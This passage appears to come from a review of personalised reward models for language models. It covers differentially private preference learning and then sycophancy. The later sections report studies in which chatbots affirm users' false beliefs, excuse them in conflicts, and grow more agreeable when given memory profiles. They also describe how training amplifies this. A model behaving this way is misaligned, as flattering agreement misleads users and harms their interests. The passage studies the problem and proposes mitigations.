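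The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on whether it protects a single choice (record-level privacy) or everything one person contributed (user-level privacy). It also depends on who adds the noise. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) distinguishes a local model, in which the developer sees only noisy labels, from a central model, in which the developer holds the real labels and protects only the results.

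The usual local method for preference labels is randomised response, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines as follows:

- Report the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).
- Report the opposite label otherwise.

At ε = 1, the true label survives with probability 73%. If a user picks the shorter response 70% of the time, the reports show it winning 59% of the time (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27). The developer can correct for the flips with

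estimated share = (reported share − 0.27) / 0.46.

Dividing by 0.46 also magnifies the random error, so matching the original precision requires at least (1/0.46)², or about 4.7, times as many choices. This hardly matters for 10,000 choices pooled from many users, where the standard error in this example is about one percentage point. For one user's ten choices, the standard error is 34 points, compared with 14 without the noise.

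Even with this much noise, ten reports can reveal a consistent taste. Suppose an attacker knows that someone either always picks the shorter response or always picks the longer one. Each report is right 73% of the time, so taking the majority of ten reports identifies the taste 93% of the time. The guarantee of ε = 1 applies to each choice separately, and the total privacy loss over all ten can reach ε = 10.

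To keep a user's total ε at 1, randomised response has to give each of the ten labels an ε of 0.1. Each label is then reported correctly with probability 52.5%, and matching the precision of labels without added noise takes about 400 times as many choices. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that with this approach the error bound for a pooled reward model gets worse as each user contributes more choices, because the extra noise outweighs the extra data.

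Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages the updates from each user's choices and adds noise only to the combined result, so more choices per user reduce the error. The developer has to hold the real labels. The method also removes outliers so that less noise can hide any one person, but the outliers may include people with unusual tastes, who stand to gain most from personalisation.

### Private preference optimisation

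Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adds noise to the size and direction of each DPO update. Let ψ, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the usual update for a pair. It is large when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

If ψ = 0.4 and ε = 1, the new strength is 0.98 with probability 73% and −1.18 with probability 27%, which averages to 0.4. If the user had made the opposite choice, the same two updates would be possible with their probabilities reversed. An observer who sees the update therefore learns no more about the user's choice than they would from a label under randomised response.

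PrivDPO's updates are algebraically identical to those from randomised response, which randomly flips labels, when the loss is corrected for the flips. Zhang and colleagues describe a corrected loss that differs only by a constant factor. Jiang and colleagues compare PrivDPO with randomised response that lacks this correction, so PrivDPO's advantage shows that the correction is worthwhile but doesn't show that the principle is new.

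They trained on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of real choices. The table shows how often the reward implied by each policy ranked held-out pairs correctly at ε = 1:

| Model | Randomised response, uncorrected | PrivDPO | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Privacy protection lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 points. At the stricter setting of ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose the private policies' answers over ordinary DPO's 40% to 49% of the time. The standard technique of adding noise to every parameter's update also protects the prompts and responses, but it did much worse, reaching only 55% accuracy with Qwen even at ε = 16.

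Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover training labels. Across three datasets, ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points over what it could predict without memorised data. PrivDPO reduced this advantage to less than one point.

These results concern a single policy shared by all users, trained on enough choices to average out the noise. PrivDPO also assumes that prompts and responses are public, which they rarely are in private chats. Its guarantee covers one choice, used once in training, and the researchers list user-level protection as future work.

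### Why the two aims conflict

User-level privacy requires the output to stay nearly the same when one person's data change, but a personal reward model is useful only if its output changes a great deal in response to that person's data.

Suppose there are two kinds of user with opposite tastes, and a system announces which kind a particular person is. Let p be the probability that it is right for either kind. With user-level privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0,

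p ≤ e × (1 − p), so p ≤ 73%.

No amount of feedback can raise this limit, so the system must be wrong about at least 27% of such users.

A privacy guarantee needs to cover only what other people can see, because users don't need protection from their own reward models. With reward factorisation, developers can learn the base rewards from many people with differential privacy. Each device can then fit its user's weights to that user's choices without adding noise, so even a set of ten choices loses no information. This approach serves people with rare tastes less well, because private training limits how much a few people can influence the base rewards.

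*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes a system that protects the shared part. It groups similar choices, fits a reward model to each group and adds noise at both stages. It then uses the reward models to pick better and worse responses from several new ones to public prompts. Developers can reuse the resulting synthetic dataset without further privacy loss. The system also protects the original prompts, but only at the level of single records. It discards groups with too few choices, which is one way uncommon preferences can disappear.

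At ε = 2, a small model trained on the synthetic data had a win rate of 56%, against 37% for the same model trained on the real data. Privacy noise can't explain this improvement, but the synthetic data contain newly written responses, which were probably better than the originals. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the privacy protection reduces performance.

### Where to keep the personal part

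Developers can combine three kinds of protection, each of which leaves something exposed:

| Approach | What it protects | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the personal part on the device | Past choices and the user's weights or persona | Responses, and any updates sent to the server | The device has to store and run part of the system |
| Protect only the shared part | Each person's influence on the shared model | The personal part, wherever it is stored | Rare tastes may be lost |
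| Let users inspect and delete their profiles | Whatever they remove, from later use | Anything already learned or disclosed | Less evidence for personalisation |

Keeping the weights on the device is harder when the language model runs on a server, because the server normally needs some information about the user to tailor a response. With best-of-n selection, the server could instead send several drafts, and the device could use its private reward model to choose one. The user's next message might still reveal which draft they read. This arrangement also would not stop the leaks that Huang and colleagues measured, because a reply sent to a hotel or colleague reveals the same cues wherever the profile is stored.

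Written personas are the easiest to inspect because users can read them. A profile is simple to delete when it is separate from the shared model. But deleting it doesn't remove what the shared model learned from that person's choices, or erase the copies of an embedding that a server has sent to other devices. It also doesn't undo what the recipient of an earlier message inferred from it.

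## When does satisfying a user's preferences do harm?

A reward model could be a poor target for training even if it kept all of a user's data private and predicted every choice correctly. It learns what people pick, and people sometimes pick an answer that confirms a mistaken belief over one that corrects it. After a quarrel, someone may prefer hearing that they did nothing wrong to advice that would help them make peace. A user may also want a cruel message about a colleague, and a reward based only on the user's preferences doesn't account for the colleague's interests.

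Most research on these harms concerns sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, warns that emotional support can become endorsement. It cites reports of people who told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, while the chatbot kept affirming their increasingly detached account of reality. A chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them, but a preference label doesn't record whether the user liked the comfort or the agreement.

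### Losing the counterweight

Suppose 10% of people hold a false belief, and they choose an answer that endorses it over one that corrects it 80% of the time. Everyone else chooses the endorsement 10% of the time. A random sample of people would then choose the endorsement 17% of the time, and a reward fitted to their pooled choices is 1.59 higher for the correction. A reward fitted to one believer's choices is 1.39 higher for the endorsement. Both rewards describe their own data accurately, but only the pooled one includes the judgement of people who don't hold the false belief.

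Pooling provides this counterweight only if other people judge the answers to believers' questions. People who hold a false belief write most of the prompts that assume it, so when people judge answers to their own prompts, believers judge most of those answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but do not test that such data produce more sycophantic rewards, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, personalised reward models are especially vulnerable to this problem, since most of the evidence about a user is that user's judgement of answers to their own prompts.

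Training the policy can then turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. If every answer endorsing the false belief has a reward that is higher by g than every answer correcting it, the usual objective multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(g/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time and β = 0.1. If a user picks the endorsement in 52.5% of comparisons, g is 0.1 and training raises the endorsement rate to 40%. At 57.4%, g is 0.3 and the rate rises to 83%.

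Pooled rewards can also favour agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

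### Do people choose agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined choices by real people in three datasets. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

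| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Arena, where voters often favoured responses that supported an invalid moral claim. Community Alignment recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values, and they may have judged responses more critically than Arena visitors, who chose what they liked. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who judged the responses.

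These averages don't show how much individuals differ. A gap near zero could mean that nobody cares about agreement, or that some people seek it and others dislike it. In the second case, a personalised reward model would learn to be sycophantic towards the people who seek agreement.

The wording of a reward's criteria can also make it favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring criteria for 20 values chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria and, for comparison, with an opposite set. On average, the models trained with the original sets wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite sets. For 20 randomly selected values, sometimes the original criteria led to more wrongful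 agreement and sometimes the opposite criteria did.

The effect is modest, but it matters for reward models such as P-GenRM, which generate criteria from a description of the user. If a user is described as valuing support, the model could generate a criterion that rewards agreement, even if that user has never chosen a false answer over a true one.

### A test of personal reward models

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether fitting a reward model to one person damages its other abilities. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

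The losses appeared with two kinds of simulated user. Users of one kind differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted, so none of their stated preferences called for unsafe answers or bad reasoning. The reward models probably lost some of what they had learned earlier when they were trained on the users' preferences. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of choices might have the same effect, whether the choices came from one person or many.

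Safety and reasoning scores stayed about the same when models were fitted to individual annotators, in a test with five real annotators of Reddit summaries. This is only mildly reassuring, because each annotator agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, so fitting a model to any one of them was close to fitting it to the group.

The experiment also involved fine-tuning a complete reward model for each user. Methods that keep a shared model fixed and fit only a few weights can't overwrite what the shared model has learned, although those weights can still keep it from affecting the reward.

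### What memory does to answers

Other studies test language models that are given information about a user in their prompts, without a personalised reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, each written for a particular synthetic persona. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that persona just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different persona made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the message. The increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

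Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real histories from 38 US college students, who had each chatted with GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks. The researchers asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another language model classified the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

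| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profile, a summary of what the model has learned about the user, came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and this instruction may account for much of the increase in sycophancy. Synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised sycophancy, by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when it was given information about the user, though even without any context it excused the user in 41% of its answers.

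The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Their conversations made no significant difference to the match overall, but the explanations matched more closely when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately. Personalisation research aims to improve a model's knowledge of the user, and this can therefore lead to more mirroring.

People may not notice when a chatbot gives them unwarranted agreement. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people, about two thirds of whom debated a chatbot told to oppose their opinion. The chatbot's stance moved by an average of 1.48 points on a five-point scale when it had personal details about the participant and 1.19 when it didn't, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors. Participants rated the two versions as about equally sycophantic. If users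 can't detect unwarranted agreement, collecting more of their choices won't teach a reward model to avoid it.

### Personal details where they don't belong

A system can also use what it knows about someone when the question doesn't call for it. If a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, an answer full of kitchen comparisons may be tiresome. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalisation, a term they also apply to repetitive answers and sycophancy. Their benchmark has 1,700 synthetic questions based on the dialogue histories of 20 users. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%, and the more elaborate systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval of past conversations.

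Part of this drop is built into the comparison, because a model without memory has no personal details to misuse and so scored nearly 100% on avoiding irrelevant ones. The results on false factual claims are more informative. On a scale where 100 means full resistance to such claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and 38 to 44 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 without memory and 56 to 62 with it.

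These results apply most directly to reward models that read a persona or past choices in their prompts, since these are also language models and may give too much weight to personal details. They are weaker evidence about reward models that store a user as a few numbers. A chatbot with memory may agree with users more because of its earlier training, whereas a personalised reward model learns to favour agreement mainly when the user's choices favour it. Only Dong and colleagues' experiment tested reward models fitted to individuals, and it did not measure sycophancy.

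### Who should set the limits?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that many benefits of personalisation come with a matching risk. A more useful assistant may encourage over-reliance, and one that seems more understanding may encourage unhealthy attachment. Some of these harms arise because the system works too well, so predicting preferences better would not remove them. *Personalisation within bounds* proposes three layers of control, in which national or international rules set limits that neither developers nor users can change, developers can add their own limits, and users adjust the system within both.

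One argument for leaving more to users is that the alternative, a pooled reward, reflects the people who supplied the data. Kirk and colleagues describe current practice as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", and in one dataset they cite, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. A pooled reward used to balance one user's judgement may therefore reflect the tastes of a few strangers. Personalisation can give users more control over a tool that otherwise follows its developer's values, provided that they choose freely how it uses their data.

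*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* accepts this argument but keeps some limits on personalisation. It argues that users should decide style, tone and level of detail, because these mainly affect them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to other people should not depend on anyone's preferences. Personalisation on value-laden topics needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. In response to the objection that personalised models could manipulate people, the paper argues that a model built for the majority also influences everyone else by imposing the majority's norms.

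Fixed limits are easiest to defend when someone outside the conversation could be hurt, because that person hasn't agreed to the risk. They also let regulators check systems against a common standard, which is difficult if every user's system behaves differently. Fixing accuracy in a private chat needs a different justification, because a false answer may mainly hurt the person who wanted it. A better one is that people who ask a factual question usually want the truth, and they can't knowingly accept an error they don't recognise.

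A novelist can choose to receive encouragement and no criticism, knowing that the praise will be one-sided. A patient who asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine hasn't given the same kind of consent to a one-sided answer, even if they have always preferred reassuring ones. Applying the same limit on personalisation to both requests would be too strict for the novelist or too loose for the patient.

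### A shared term in the reward

One technical form of a limit subtracts a penalty from every user's reward when a response breaks a shared rule:

total reward = personal reward − λ × violation.

If personal rewards can grow without bound, they can outweigh the penalty set by any fixed λ. If developers rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as Poddar and colleagues did, a penalty above 1 ensures that a response that breaks the rule scores below one that doesn't, whatever the user prefers. LoRe's non-negative weights give a weaker guarantee, which is that an unsafe response can't score above a safe one if every base reward ranks the unsafe one lower.

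Dong and colleagues describe a softer approach that trains a reward model on a mixture of two losses. One trains it to predict each person's choices using their identity, and the other trains it to predict the same choices for a generic user. This helps the model apply what it learns from one person's data to others, but it doesn't limit how far a particular user's score can depart from the shared one.

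Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for endorsing false claims that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.1 would keep the rate at 20% for the user whose g is 0.1. The same penalty would leave the user with a g of 0.3 at 65%, so a penalty designed for the average user is too small for those who most want agreement. Developers would have to adjust the penalty for each user or make it large enough for everyone.

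Such a penalty requires a program to recognise endorsement. People often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse a belief by omission, so the policy may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. An imperfect detector can still help. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection, though they did not test their own version. A single shared detector is also much easier to audit than a separate reward model for every user.

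### Scoring accuracy separately

Another approach is to set a minimum accuracy and let the user's preferences decide among the answers that meet it. Suppose the system has three drafts:

| Draft | Personal reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's mistake | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Corrects it gently | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Corrects it bluntly | 0.3 | 0.95 |

Adding the two scores selects the gentle correction, but if the personal reward counts four times as much, the sycophantic draft wins by 3.8 to 3.7. If drafts must score at least 0.8 for accuracy, the gentle correction wins however much weight the personal reward gets. An accuracy minimum also works when the personal reward model stays on the user's device, since the server can remove inaccurate drafts before sending the rest.

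Many questions have no answer that a program can check, and developers who score accuracy on contested topics may impose their own opinions. The limit could apply only to claims that evidence clearly refutes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use separate labels for claims that are invalid, contested, based on values or impossible to verify, and their automatic grader matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement in about 92% of cases. Best-of-n selection would favour any errors in such a grader that suited the user. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately, so that an evaluator doesn't mistake politeness for endorsement of a false premise.

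### Personalising style but not facts

The simplest rule is to let the user's profile affect an answer's style but not its claims. This is hard to apply because style affects content. A short answer must omit something, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate. Users also need different facts. A patient with a nut allergy, for example, needs a warning that other readers don't.

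The rule can allow for this by letting the profile affect which true statements an answer includes, but not whether it treats a statement as true. Developers can test the second part by asking the same factual question with different profiles or stated opinions. The verdict on a factual claim should stay the same every time, whereas in the earlier tests of personalised models, a prediction that never changed was a sign of failure. The test would miss an answer that misleads by selecting true statements in a biased way, so someone would also have to check what each version leaves out.

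A stricter option is to withhold the profile when it isn't needed to answer a question, but the system then has to recognise when that is the case. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods that did most to reduce over-personalisation improved the model's score by up to 20%, but often made it worse, by up to 8.5%, at using memories it needed. For example, a filter that leaves out a user's interest in cooking when they ask about web security may also leave out their food allergy when they ask what to make for dinner.
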